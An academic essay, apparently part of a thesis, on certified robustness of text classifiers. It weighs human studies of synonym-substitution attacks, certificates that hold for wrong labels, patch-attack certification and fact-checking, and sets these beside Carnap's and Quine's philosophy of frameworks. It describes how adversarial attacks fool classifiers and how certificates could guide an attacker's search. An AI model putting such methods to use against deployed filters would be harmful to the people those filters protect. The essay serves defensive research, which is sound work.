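The source of the replacement words seems to matter a good deal. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, explain that TextFooler and Alzantot's attack draw replacements from neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, as the table of Jia and colleagues does, while PWWS draws them from WordNet. Readers kept the original label for about 85% of the texts from TextFooler and FGA and 75% of those from PWWS, but for only 55% to 71% of those from the three attacks that use a masked language model. Such a model proposes words that fit the sentence, and "terrible" fits "The film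 was ..." as well as "good" does.

Changing words in a text may change its correct label even if the result reads naturally. Participants were less suspicious of BAE's texts than of those from any other attack except FGA, but they gave nearly half of BAE's texts the opposite label. Overall, they suspected a computer's involvement in 60.33% of the altered texts. They found 45.28% of the changed words in the texts they suspected, and 52.38% when they knew how many to look for. Suspicion matters to an attacker whose message must get past a human reader as well as a filter, but it doesn't affect whether a label is correct.

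Ratings of meaning were lower than the labels might suggest. Even FGA's average of 2.67 lies between "somehow" and "almost". People often accept that a review is still favourable but not that it still says the same thing. Texts with more changed words kept less of their meaning, although the researchers found no correlation between the number of changes and the share of original labels.

### From attacks to certified sets

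These percentages describe the texts that the attacks selected, so they don't estimate rates for whole perturbation sets. Each attack searched for texts that changed a classifier's label, and a good classifier should change its label when a substitution turns praise into criticism. The search therefore tends to select variants that should get a new label, which may be much rarer in the set as a whole. However, a certificate covers every variant, including the rare ones.

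The FGA result is the most relevant to synonym tables, and it is fairly reassuring. But the FGA texts had at most 20% of their words changed, while the certificates of Jia and colleagues cover texts in which every word with a listed substitute is changed at once. The number of judgements was also modest, since 378 participants labelled five altered texts each, which gave about 210 labels per attack on average. By a rough calculation, FGA's gap of 4.6 points is not significant at the study's strict 1% threshold but would be at the more usual 5%, on the same one-sided test.

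Chiang and Lee checked substitutions against a dictionary instead of asking readers. Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news items, only about 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. For example, "commend" fits the sense of "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense. Among the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 per attacked word were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. Even if all of these synonyms were among the nearest eight neighbours, they would fill less than a sixth of a full list in a table like that of Jia and colleagues.

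Chiang and Lee infer that most of the other neighbours are unsuitable as replacements. Readers of TextFooler's texts, which draw on the same kind of neighbours, still kept the original label 85.9% of the time. The two findings are compatible because TextFooler filters its candidates further, and a word that no dictionary lists as a synonym may still leave a review favourable. Chiang and Lee's figures are stronger evidence against calling such a table a list of synonyms than against using it to certify sentiment.

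Later studies with human judges have reached very different results for different programs, so each program's rewordings have to be checked separately. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges found that 7% of the attack's texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The paper suggests that the attack's use of masked language models may explain many of the changed meanings. In *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), two annotators compared 100 generated sentences with their originals and judged 99% equivalent. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), readers compared a small sample of scientific abstracts with reworded versions, without being told which was which, and generally found the same core content in both.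 The researchers included a pair with a reversed result to check that readers would notice a real change.

A language model can do the checking more cheaply than human readers. In *perturber* (2026), a model rated formatting changes as always keeping the meaning and gave word-level changes a score of 0.74. But a certifier who relies on such a score also assumes that the model's ratings would match those of human readers.

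### The label assumption

Some definitions of robustness require the correct label, not just a constant one. In *When to Trust AI*, a network is locally robust if it gives the true label y at every point near x. Applied to text, this becomes

f(x') = y for every x' in S(x).

Here y is the correct label of the original text x. A proof can establish the formula without anyone considering what label x' deserves. To conclude that f classifies every variant correctly, the certifier needs a further premise, the label assumption:

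y is the correct label for every x' in S(x).

If the correct label is the one that competent readers would choose, the label assumption is a prediction about how they will answer. The assumption is easy to overlook because the definition uses the same letter for the label of the original and of all its variants. A classifier that gave every BAE text in the study the label of its original would be right every time under the label assumption, but 55.4% of the time judged by the participants' answers. Its certificates could all be true even though readers chose a different label for many of the texts.

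A certifier could try to make the label assumption true by definition, using a device of Carnap's that Ebbs (2019) describes in *Carnap on Analyticity and Existence*. In 1952, Carnap proposed that the builder of a formal language may stipulate, as meaning postulates, sentences that logic alone does not make true, such as "All ravens are black". Anyone who uses the language must then interpret "raven" and "black" so that the sentence is true, whatever birds they observe. In the same way, a certifier could stipulate that "correct label" means the original's label throughout S(x). No reader could then refute the label assumption, but the certifier could no longer tell a user that the classifier agrees with readers, because "correct" in this language does not depend on readers' judgments.

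### Quine's objection and Carnap's reply

Carnap's defence of stipulation requires a clear difference between adopting a language and asserting something in it. In *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, Quine (1951) denies that there is one and also criticises how Carnap separates internal from external questions.

That criticism concerns variables. If a language reserves the letters m and n for numbers, "Are there numbers?" covers everything those letters can stand for, and Quine calls it a category question. "Are there prime numbers above a hundred?" covers only some of those things, so he calls it a subclass question. He reads Carnap's external questions as category questions that people ask before adopting the language. But if a language uses the same letters for numbers and everything else, "Are there numbers?" is a subclass question too. Mathematicians often reserve letters merely to save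 space, so Quine concludes that the distinction depends on a typographical choice that makes no logical difference.

One can extend Quine's argument to perturbation sets, which he did not discuss. A certifier can reserve x' for members of S(x) and write "for every x', f(x') = f(x)", or use a general variable and write "for every text t, if t is in S(x), then f(t) = f(x)". "Are there any permitted rewordings?" is a category question in the first notation and a subclass question in the second. The two certificates are equivalent, so the choice of variables cannot turn S into a framework.

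Several commentators, including Graham Bird and Amie Thomasson, argue that Quine imposed his distinction on Carnap, and that for Carnap "Are there physical objects?" has an empirical answer once someone has adopted the language of things. Ebbs uses Carnap's own writings to defend Quine. Carnap defined external questions as questions about a system of entities as a whole, which fits category questions. He also held that anyone who admits variables for a kind of entity must admit a concept that applies to everything in their range. For numbers, "m = m" can serve as that concept. "There are numbers" then follows in one step from "five = five", and "There are physical objects" has an equally trivial proof. In *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories*, Morris (2023) agrees with Quine and Ebbs that external questions are category questions, but not that the internal versions have trivial answers.

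Quine thought that Carnap could give up the distinction between kinds of question and still say what he wanted, provided he could separate analytic sentences, which are true by the rules of a language, from synthetic ones, whose truth depends on facts. Quine's deeper objection was to this separation, for reasons he had given earlier in 1951 in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". As Ebbs explains, Quine accepted logical truths such as "Unmarried men are unmarried". But he argued that Carnap had failed to explain in scientific terms what makes sentences such as "Bachelors are unmarried" analytic, since they become logical truths only when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Ebbs concludes that Carnap's view of existence questions, in its most general form, relies on sentences that are analytic only because someone has stipulated them as meaning postulates, and that this reliance is what gives Quine's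 criticism its force.

Without the separation, Quine sees only differences of degree. In his view, experience confirms science as a whole or shows that something in it must change, and statements of logic and mathematics are further from observation than reports of experiments. Carnap called the choice of a framework a matter of convenience, and Quine agrees "only if the same be conceded for every scientific hypothesis".

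The objection has some force for perturbation sets, although applying it to them also extends Quine's argument. Suppose the table allows "passable" for "good", and readers call "Passable film, okay story" negative although the original review was positive. The certifier could strike "passable" from the table, keep the text and give it a new label, or redefine "correct label". The certifier could also decide that the readers were wrong, which isn't absurd, since the participants in the study disagreed with the dataset about one original in nine. The readers' answers do not determine which option to choose. A certifier who strikes out "passable" may do so only because they no longer believe that it preserves the label, and it is then hard to say whether they have changed a language or a belief.

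Carnap held that facts may make a framework advisable without making it true. By this standard, the readers' answers make the longer table a poor choice for certifying sentiment but do not refute it.

This is a good defence of the table, but not of the label assumption if the certifier presents that assumption to a user in ordinary English. The certifier is then predicting how people will read certain texts, not proposing a way to speak. Quine may be right that no sharp line separates predictions from proposals, but the distinction is clear enough for practical purposes, because a survey of readers could refute the prediction without giving anyone a reason to recheck the arithmetic in a certificate.

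### Gödel's objection

Kurt Gödel asked how anyone can know that a stipulation is harmless. He wrote his criticism for a volume on Carnap but withdrew it, and it was not published until 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel argued that mathematics can count as a set of linguistic rules without empirical content only if someone proves that the rules have no empirical consequences. This requires proving the rules consistent, because every sentence follows from a contradiction, including sentences about what we will observe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent framework with enough mathematics can prove its own consistency. The proof needs a stronger framework, whose consistency is also in question.

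Steve Awodey and André Carus replied that Carnap needs his rules to be consistent but does not need a proof that they are. Gödel treated the principle of tolerance as a claim to be established, but for Carnap it was closer to a proposal about how to proceed. Carnap knew that his consistency proof for Language II used a richer language and gave no absolute certainty. If a system turned out to be contradictory, people would change its rules. Some philosophers, including Michael Potter, still think that Gödel refuted the principle.

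Gödel's question is useful to ask about the label assumption, though neither side was discussing text classifiers. Taken in the ordinary sense, the assumption has empirical consequences, because it implies that readers will call "Passable film" positive if "Good film" is positive and the table permits the change. It can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the table also allows "passable" for "dull", and "Dull film" is negative. "Passable film" then belongs to both perturbation sets and receives both labels. Certificates do not lead to this contradiction, because the classifier gives "Passable film" only one label.

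A certifier can find such contradictions despite the incompleteness theorem, because the texts and word lists are finite. Two texts of the same length share a variant if, at every position, at least one word is permitted for both, counting the original words. A computer can check this for every pair of reviews with different labels. Awodey and Carus's reply means that a certifier may use a table before running the check, but here the check is easy enough that there is little reason to skip it.

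The label assumption can pass the check and still be false. If the table allows "dull" for "good" and no negative review in the collection shares a variant with a positive one, the stipulated labels are consistent. Readers will still reject many of them. Awodey and Carus defend Carnap's freedom to adopt rules without a prior proof, but the label assumption is a prediction about readers, so their defense doesn't cover it. The certificate itself meets Gödel's demand much better, because a proof that f is constant over S(x) implies nothing about what any reader will say.

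### What the certifier can decide and what readers decide

The certifier can choose the texts in S(x) and define what counts as preserving them. For instance, *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to reworded prompts, treats two prompts as equivalent if the expected answer stays the same, even when the style differs. No evidence could refute that definition, but whether a given program's changes meet it is a factual question, which the researchers checked using human and model judges.

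The same division appears in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026). Three annotators rated 100 pairs of texts for each of eight transformations, once for how well the transformation worked while keeping the meaning and once for fluency, for a total of 4,800 ratings. The benchmark admits transformations that average at least 3 out of 5. The researchers chose that threshold and could have set it at 4, but the ratings came from the annotators. An average also hides individual failures, since a transformation would reach 3 if half its results scored 5 and half scored 1. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but the label assumption applies to every member of the perturbation set.

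In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) don't assume that a modified text keeps its original label. For classification tasks, four annotators label each modified text without knowing the original's label. The researchers discard a text if the annotators find it neutral or can't decide, and otherwise record the annotators' label. A model then has to be right about both versions, so it should change its answer when an added "not" reverses a review. The requirement becomes f(x') = y(x') instead of f(x') = y, where y(x') is the label that readers give to x'.

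This works because each test has only about 100 texts per task. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), people also make the final decision about every altered text, after two language models have checked whether its label still holds. Nobody could read every text in a typical synonym set of Jia and colleagues. To claim that the classifier is right about all of them, a certifier has to generalise from the variants people have read, and a single variant that deserves another label makes the claim false.

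The certifier also chooses which readers judge the substitutions. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, native speakers gave lower ratings than people with limited English for how well the meaning was preserved, but proficiency made no difference to the labels. The choice of readers may therefore affect a claim that the variants mean the same thing more than a claim that they deserve the same label.

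## Case: true certificates for wrong predictions

A classifier can receive a true certificate for a text it labelled wrongly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this possibility, together with the limits of the sets people usually certify, makes certificates less useful for security than their name suggests. They warn that today's guarantees may be "more security theater than actual security", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They write mostly about images, but their first theorem applies unchanged to text.

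### The nearest input with a different label

Researchers often describe a certificate's radius as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an altered input that fools the classifier. Cullen and colleagues consider this imprecise, because the radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The usual description fits when the classifier has correctly labelled an unaltered input. If an attacker has already altered the input, the nearest input with a different label may be the harmless original.

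Suppose a filter labels a spammer's message "spam". The spammer changes five words, and the filter labels the new version "not spam" and certifies that no further change of up to two words will alter that label. The certificate may well be true, since the original is five words away and therefore outside the perturbation set. The original could even have a true two-word certificate for the label "spam", because the two perturbation sets have no text in common.

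Cullen and colleagues state in their first theorem that a certificate may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so one cannot tell from the certificate alone whether anyone has attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label with an expected vote share of 0.75, so every input gets a certificate. Under the masking method described earlier, with two words of a 20-word text visible in each copy, that share is also enough to certify the label against any two changes. If the constant label is "not spam", every 20-word spam message gets a true certificate for "not spam".

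Certified accuracy reveals this classifier's flaw. If half the test messages are spam, the classifier certifies its predictions on all of them, but its certified accuracy is only 50%. Researchers can calculate certified accuracy because they know the correct labels of their test messages, but a user does not know the correct label of a new message.

Test data can still give the user some idea of how often certified labels are wrong. In the example from the first section, 74 of 100 reviews received certificates and 70 of those had the correct label, so about 95% of the certified labels were correct. The user cannot calculate this figure from the certified accuracy of 70% alone. But the 95% applies to new reviews only if they resemble the test reviews, and an attacker has no reason to keep them similar.

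The theorem correctly describes what a certificate implies, but certificates might still be weaker evidence if attacked inputs receive them less often. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked inputs may tend to get smaller certificates, because these inputs often lie near the border between two labels, but they call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. They conclude that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable information a certification method currently provides. That seems wrong for most methods, which may withhold a certificate even when the label is the same across the whole perturbation set.

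### Could a certificate guarantee the correct label?

The point about wrong labels is undisputed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, makes the same point. It adds that certifying correctness would require the true label while the classifier is running, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) seems to come closer than that. It describes learning methods that give a radius within which the prediction on an altered input is correct, not merely unchanged. This is possible if one knows enough about how the correct labels are arranged. Suppose every text has a score, and the correct label is positive above some unknown threshold and negative below it. If a training text with a score of 0.6 is positive, every text with a higher score must be positive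 too. A new text with a score of 0.8 is therefore positive, and if an attacker changed its score by less than 0.2, the original text was positive as well.

*Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) extends this line of work to numerical predictions and derives a safe range for each, even if an adversary has corrupted a limited number of training examples.

The guarantee in the example depends on the premise that a single threshold separates the labels correctly. That is a factual claim about the texts and their readers, and it would be hard to defend for film reviews.

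### When the text may already be altered

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem that appears to contradict the one about wrong labels. They consider a classifier that answers only when it can certify its label for every input within a distance ε, and show that whenever it answers, the input is not an adversarial example. The proof assumes that the attacker moved the original input by at most ε. The original is then within ε of the input the classifier received, so the certificate covers it and the attack has not changed the label.

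The two theorems are compatible. In the spam example, the spammer changed five words and the certificate covered only two, so the assumption about the attacker fails. If the filter had instead labelled the original message "not spam", the spammer would not have needed to change anything. The message would still have reached the inbox, but it would not count as an adversarial example in Mangal and colleagues' sense, because no alteration changed its label. Cullen and colleagues grant that a certificate guarantees that the label stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified distance.

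For text, the proof also requires that the original be in the altered text's perturbation set whenever the altered text is in the original's. This is automatic when the set contains everything within a certain distance, but a synonym table may not satisfy it. In a table of the eight nearest neighbours, like that of Jia and colleagues, "decent" may be on the list for "good" while "good" is missing from the list for "decent", because eight other words are closer. A certificate for "The film was decent" would then not cover the original, "The film was good". The table of Ye and colleagues meets the requirement because the similarity of two words is the same in both directions. A set that permits only deletions does not meet it, because undoing a deletion takes an insertion.

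*MRCert*, by Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), addresses altered inputs directly, though for images. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who studied changed prompts.) The attacker covers part of the image with a patch, such as a sticker. Earlier methods that mask regions of the image can certify many clean images, but if a patch changes the classifier's label for one of them, these methods cannot certify the patched version. *MRCert* tests more combinations of masks so that it can recover the original label and certify it.

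The researchers attacked 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, using patches 16 pixels wide. Among the patched images that fooled the underlying classifier, *MRCert* returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, while the earlier masking method did so for none. With patches 32 pixels wide, *MRCert*'s rate was 24.8%.

These certificates assume that every input is either clean or altered by one patch within the stated size, and that the classifier labels the clean image correctly. *MRCert* warns that a rival method with 71.4% accuracy on clean images may certify wrong labels when the second assumption fails. *MRCert*'s own method mislabels almost a fifth of clean ImageNet images, so it may also certify wrong labels, though less often.

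### Changing the way distance is measured

The second theorem of Cullen and colleagues concerns inputs that are lists of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. An ℓp ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of a particular one, and p specifies the distance measure. ℓ1 distance is the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers. ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference. With two numbers per input, the balls are a diamond, a disc and a square. The cubes that Casadio and colleagues drew around embedded sentences are ℓ∞ balls.

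Suppose a certifier guarantees the label within ℓp distance r, but the attacker's limit is a different distance, ℓq. If each input has d numbers, the theorem states that the guarantee covers every change up to an ℓq distance of

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r,

and that beyond this distance there are changes it does not cover. Small images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. For an ℓ2 guarantee of radius 1 and an attacker limited in ℓ∞ distance, the formula gives 784^(−1/2) = 1/28, or about 0.036. The guarantee therefore covers a change to every pixel at once only if no pixel changes by more than 0.036 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or if smaller changes elsewhere make up for it.

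| Change to the image | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | Within the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Nine pixels by 0.3 each | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| All 784 pixels by 0.03 each | 23.5 | 0.84 | 0.03 | Yes |
| All 784 pixels by 0.04 each | 31.4 | 1.12 | 0.04 | No |

The last change is the second smallest in ℓ∞ distance, but it is the only one the guarantee does not cover. The certificate does not establish whether it would change the label.

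The certifier may have chosen the distance because it suits the method of proof. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training certifiable networks, uses ℓ∞ partly because methods that propagate bounds through a network cannot easily track the shape of an ℓ2 ball. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise (Cohen et al.) gives ℓ2 guarantees instead. Carnap's principle of tolerance permits either choice, but an attacker is not limited to changes that are small in the chosen distance.

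The formula applies to text only where numbers represent the text. In the 30-dimensional space of Casadio and colleagues, an ℓ2 guarantee of radius 0.05 would contain a cube with an ε of only about 0.009 (0.05/√30). Words have no coordinates to put into the formula, but different ways of counting changes can differ just as much. Moving the last word of a 20-word text to the front takes two edits, one deletion and one insertion, but if no word occurs twice in the text, it changes the word at all 20 positions. A certificate for two edits therefore covers the new text, but one for 19 substitutions does not.

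### What naming the set repairs

Neither theorem shows that a certificate is false, and the certificate remains a true answer to an internal question. Shortening it to "guaranteed robust" causes trouble because this leaves out the perturbation set, and listeners then have to supply one themselves.

Listeners might take the guarantee to cover every possible change. Only a classifier that gives every text the same label could meet that guarantee, because enough changes will turn any text into any other, so nobody who wants a useful classifier should want it. More plausibly, listeners will take the guarantee to cover every change an attacker would make, or every harmless rewording, but the proof alone supports neither reading.

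Naming the perturbation set removes this ambiguity. The claim "The label stays the same if anyone replaces up to two words" clearly does not cover inserted words. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) follows this practice for a different kind of certificate, which records how quickly a model loses support for a prediction as someone weakens or removes groups of evidence. The paper calls the certificate "protocol-relative" and lists what it depends on, including the trained model, the grouping of the evidence and the severity of the tests. It also states that the certificate does not prove that the prediction would survive all possible corruptions.

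A user may know the perturbation set and still be unable to judge how useful the certificate is. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 means little to someone who does not know whether all the other inputs in a collection lie within that distance or none do. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar problem with text. A certificate's figure for how far a system's answers diverge across paraphrases may be "correct but materially misleading" if the program that writes the paraphrases is poor.

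Naming the perturbation set carefully does not help with wrong labels. The constant filter's certificate could read, "The filter labels this message 'not spam', and gives the same label to every text that differs from it in at most two words." This certificate is complete and true even though the message is spam. A larger set would not help either, because the formula f(x') = f(x) does not include the correct label.

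This second misunderstanding concerns the word "robust". Most people would probably expect a robust judgment to be right as well as stable, but the formula requires only stability. In Carnap's terms, the formula is an exact explication of the ordinary concept, but it has lost some similarity to it. A certifier can include correctness by proving f(x') = y instead, where y is the correct label, but y can't be calculated from f. Carnap's demand for clear rules thus applies to the definition of "robust" as well as to the definition of S. A certifier who meets it makes clear what the proof covers, but the user must still check separately whether the label is right.

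### Is a limited guarantee worth having?

Mangal and colleagues admit that few people use certified defences and that the practical effect of this research remains unclear. They also accept that real attackers need not stay inside an ℓp ball, and they defend certification over such balls mainly as a minimum requirement. They argue that if a change too small to see alters a model's answer, the model must be relying on something no person would consider relevant and is unfit for use where security matters. They add that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. A second model could judge it, but an attacker might fool both at once.

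Their other main argument is that certification ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others soon break it, because no attack within the set can overturn a valid proof. Mangal and colleagues also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within distance ε. The proof assumes that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart and that the correct label never changes within ε of an input.

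These arguments are weaker for text than for images. An attacker can change every pixel of an image without anyone noticing, but readers usually notice a different word, and it may change the meaning, as when "love" becomes "hate". Sentences that differ in one such word violate the distance condition even when ε is a single word. The argument for a minimum requirement works best for changes that should make no difference, such as adding invisible characters to a prompt.

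A certificate also ends the cycle only for attacks within the set. An attacker who cannot succeed by replacing words may turn to inserting them, as the dispute over RanMASK showed. The program that issues the certificates must also be correct. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error in a published certifier written by three of the people behind the 2023 defence. The certifier certified any input for which the network gave every label the same score, although in a tie the slightest change can decide the label. An attacker who knew the network's internal numbers could search for such an input and receive a certificate for any radius. Such a certificate may be false even relative to its set, and naming the set would not reveal the error.

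The guarantees can also cover only very small changes. Mangal and colleagues illustrate recent progress with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, usually stored as whole steps from 0 to 255. By the formula above, if all of them change equally, the guarantee covers at most 0.65 of a step each, so raising every number by one step exceeds it. A classifier that fails even this test is plainly deficient, which supports the idea of a minimum requirement, but passing it falls far short of making a classifier secure.

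Cullen and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They agree, but think people who hear the word "guarantee" will probably become complacent and neglect other precautions. The second is that certificates are currently meant for technical users, who can be expected to know the certificates' limits. They reply that people without that knowledge also make decisions based on such systems.

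They also argue, independently of the worry about complacency, that a certificate can help an attacker. If it covers two changed words, the attacker knows that no attack with one or two changes will work and can start searching at three. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A certifier could do this and still name the perturbation set, by publishing the kind of change covered and the certified accuracy but withholding the radius for each text.

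The two papers agree on more of the mathematics than their titles suggest, and they disagree mostly about how people will use certificates. The defence is convincing for an operator who also measures accuracy and guards against other attacks, because a true guarantee over a relevant set rules out some failures that testing might miss. An operator who treats the certificate as a substitute for those precautions may be worse off than one without a certificate.

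A small search of preprints, which did not cover news or the wider web, found no reply from 2025 or 2026 that names the position paper. The closest to a reply is work on inputs that may already be altered, such as *MRCert*, which makes certificates more informative by assuming more about the attacker. The prediction about complacency remains untested. Cullen and colleagues support it by comparison with differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, where researchers have studied how people's expectations of privacy affect their behavior. They call for similar studies of certificates but report none.

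## Case: fact-checkers and European law on who judges the set

An automated fact-checker finds a claim, retrieves relevant documents and labels the claim, for example, as "true" or "false". People who spread falsehoods have a motive to fool it, so a proof that rewording cannot change the label could be valuable. In *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works that bear on guarantees for such systems. Only one applied certificates over a perturbation set directly to this field, while eleven others came from other fields and might be adaptable. The researchers warn against adapting them unchanged, because the usual sets omit much of what deceivers do.

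### Deception that leaves the material alone

Kekatos and colleagues object mainly to the ℓ∞ ball, which allows only slight changes to the numbers in an input. People who run influence operations, organised campaigns to mislead the public, paraphrase claims, crop pictures and write new captions for them. None of these edits is a slight change to every pixel. They accept that certificates over synonym tables, such as those of Jia and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, partly meet the objection, because their perturbation sets consist of rewordings.

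They then give three examples that they think neither kind of set covers. A deceiver may present a genuine photograph as a picture of another event, quote someone accurately but leave out the sentence that qualified the remark, or apply a correct statistic to the wrong population. In their view, the material stays the same and only its relation to the claim and context changes.

A larger set of altered photographs would not help with the first example, because nobody altered the photograph. Every perturbation set already contains the original input, and for that input a certificate shows only that the same input gets the same label. The quotation is less clear, because leaving out a sentence does change the text, and a set based on edit distance could include that change. But removing a twelve-word sentence takes twelve deletions, more than the median *CERT-ED* certificate covered in any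 test.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore ask for a single specification that covers the claim, the evidence and the context. Researchers would begin by defining the permitted changes to all three, including limited paraphrase, a substituted context, a shortened quotation, and a statistic moved to another population or date. They would then have to find out whether any method can prove something about all of these changes in a reasonable time.

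A list of changes would not be enough, because some changes should alter the label. Take their example claim, "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025", and suppose a classifier decides whether a document supports it. The document is a table in which total unemployment falls by 10%. If someone rewords the claim as "In 2025, unemployment in Cyprus dropped by a tenth", the classifier should still answer "supported". If a deceiver substitutes a table that shows the same fall among people under 25, the classifier should no longer answer "supported". The usual formula, f(x') = f(x), requires the label to stay the same, so it fits only the reworded claim. A certificate that covered both changes would need a rule that gives the correct label after each. Otmakhova and colleagues got such labels from annotators, but only for small tests.

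The classifier must also receive enough information to follow the rule. Suppose a minister says, "Taxes will fall. This depends on a budget surplus." A classifier that receives only "Taxes will fall" gets the same input as it would if the promise were unconditional, so no training could make it treat the two cases differently.

### What "wrong" means here

Kekatos and colleagues address the usefulness question about certificates over an ℓ∞ ball, without claiming that the certificates are false. In a table of the ways that guarantees fail, they describe the problem as "wrong specification set, not unsoundness". They say that a certificate serves the purpose of withstanding influence operations only if S is the set that an adversary actually uses.

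This is a factual judgement that someone could dispute with evidence. The researchers support it with examples but do not count how often influence operations use each technique. They also report that detectors of synthetic images and video can fail badly after changes too small to notice. An ℓ∞ ball is a reasonable set for that threat, and a newsroom that uses such a detector may want the certificate even though it offers no protection against false captions. So the ℓ∞ ball is wrong in the sense that it is inadequate for the whole task, but it may be useful for part of the task.

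They also want a language for stating exactly what a claim covers, including its population, period, measure and data version, with rules that determine when such a claim is satisfied. This is closer to a framework in Carnap's sense than any perturbation set in the earlier cases, because it would add terms and variables for periods and populations, and rules for testing statements about them. A larger perturbation set would add nothing of this kind, even if it combined claims, documents and contexts. Whether to adopt the language would be a practical question. Once people had adopted it, they could use its rules to settle whether a given table supports the claim about Cyprus.

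### Can facts be reasons for a practical choice?

If the choice is practical, there may be no real reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Alexander George, who wrote in 2012 that for Carnap, practical deliberation can "at best exert a non-rational influence" on someone choosing a framework. George argues that rules of reasoning come with a framework, so before people adopt one, they have no rules by which a fact could count for or against it. On this view, learning that deceivers write false captions might cause a certifier to change the perturbation set without giving the certifier a reason to change it.

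The charge does not apply to the choice between ordinary perturbation sets. These sets are not frameworks, so a certifier comparing them already has a language and rules of evidence, and can use both to find out what deceivers do. The charge has more force against the choice of a new language for claims. The people choosing it can discuss it in the language they already speak, but one can still ask why they should trust that language's rules.

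In *How tolerant can you be?*, Steinberger (2014) raises this problem and tries to solve it on Carnap's behalf. He thinks we can rightly criticise people who choose a framework unsuited to their goal, just as we can criticise a traveller in a hurry for choosing the longer route. He therefore separates the choice of a goal from the question of which framework best serves it. For Carnap, no fact dictates a goal, but in a reply to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan he wrote that statements about means and ends are factual. The objection to the ℓ∞ ball fits this account well, because it presupposes the goal of resisting influence operations and rests on facts about how well the set serves that goal.

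People still need rules for judging which means is best. Steinberger calls a framework that supplies such rules a selection framework. The principle of tolerance seems to apply to selection frameworks too, so people would need a further framework to choose one, another to choose that one, and so on without end.

Suppose a newsroom can afford either a certificate against word substitutions or a program that checks the context of quotations and statistics. The newsroom rates how useful each would be, from 0 to 10, under two assumptions about deceivers.

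| Option | Deceivers mostly reword claims | Deceivers mostly change the context |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate against word substitutions | 8 | 1 |
| Program that checks context | 3 | 6 |

Steinberger suggests decision theory as a possible selection framework. Under its standard rule, the newsroom multiplies each rating by the probability of the assumption, adds the results, and picks the option with the higher total. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that deceivers mostly reword claims, the certificate scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 and the program scores 3.9. If evidence about influence operations lowers that chance to 20%, the scores become 2.4 and 5.4, and the newsroom should buy the program. Here the evidence is a reason for the choice, contrary to George's charge.

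A more cautious newsroom might instead compare the worst outcomes. The certificate's lowest rating is 1 and the program's is 3, so the newsroom would buy the program even though it considered rewording more likely. The ratings do not determine which rule to use, so the regress begins with that choice.

Steinberger responds to the regress by proposing that people start with whatever rules they already use and revise them when they see how to improve them, so they never have to make infinitely many choices at once. He rejects the option of stopping the regress by declaring standard decision theory the only correct selection framework, because alternatives to it exist and because this would be the kind of dogmatism that Carnap opposed. He concedes that his proposal makes rationality relative both to a goal and to a selection framework, and that people might start with rules so bad that no amount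 of revision would lead to successful inquiry. He thinks Carnap could set this last worry aside because science was already working fairly well.

A newsroom can likewise apply its usual rule, see which falsehoods get through, and reconsider the rule. This addresses the objection that the rule is the wrong means to the newsroom's goal, but not an objection to the goal itself.

The seriousness of the puzzle may depend on what Carnap meant by a framework. In *Carnap, Language Pluralism, and Rationality*, Eklund connects Steinberger's puzzle with the relativist reading of Carnap. On the reading Eklund prefers, frameworks are simply languages, and adopting a new one need not change what counts as a good reason. Two newsrooms could then describe claims differently and still agree about the evidence on false captions.

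### Knowledge and values that correct each other

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers both the charge of irrationality and the regress with an interpretation that Howard Stein published before George or Steinberger wrote. On this interpretation, people do not need an endless series of frameworks, because their knowledge and values keep adjusting to each other. Their knowledge affects their values, which in turn affect which framework they use to state that knowledge.

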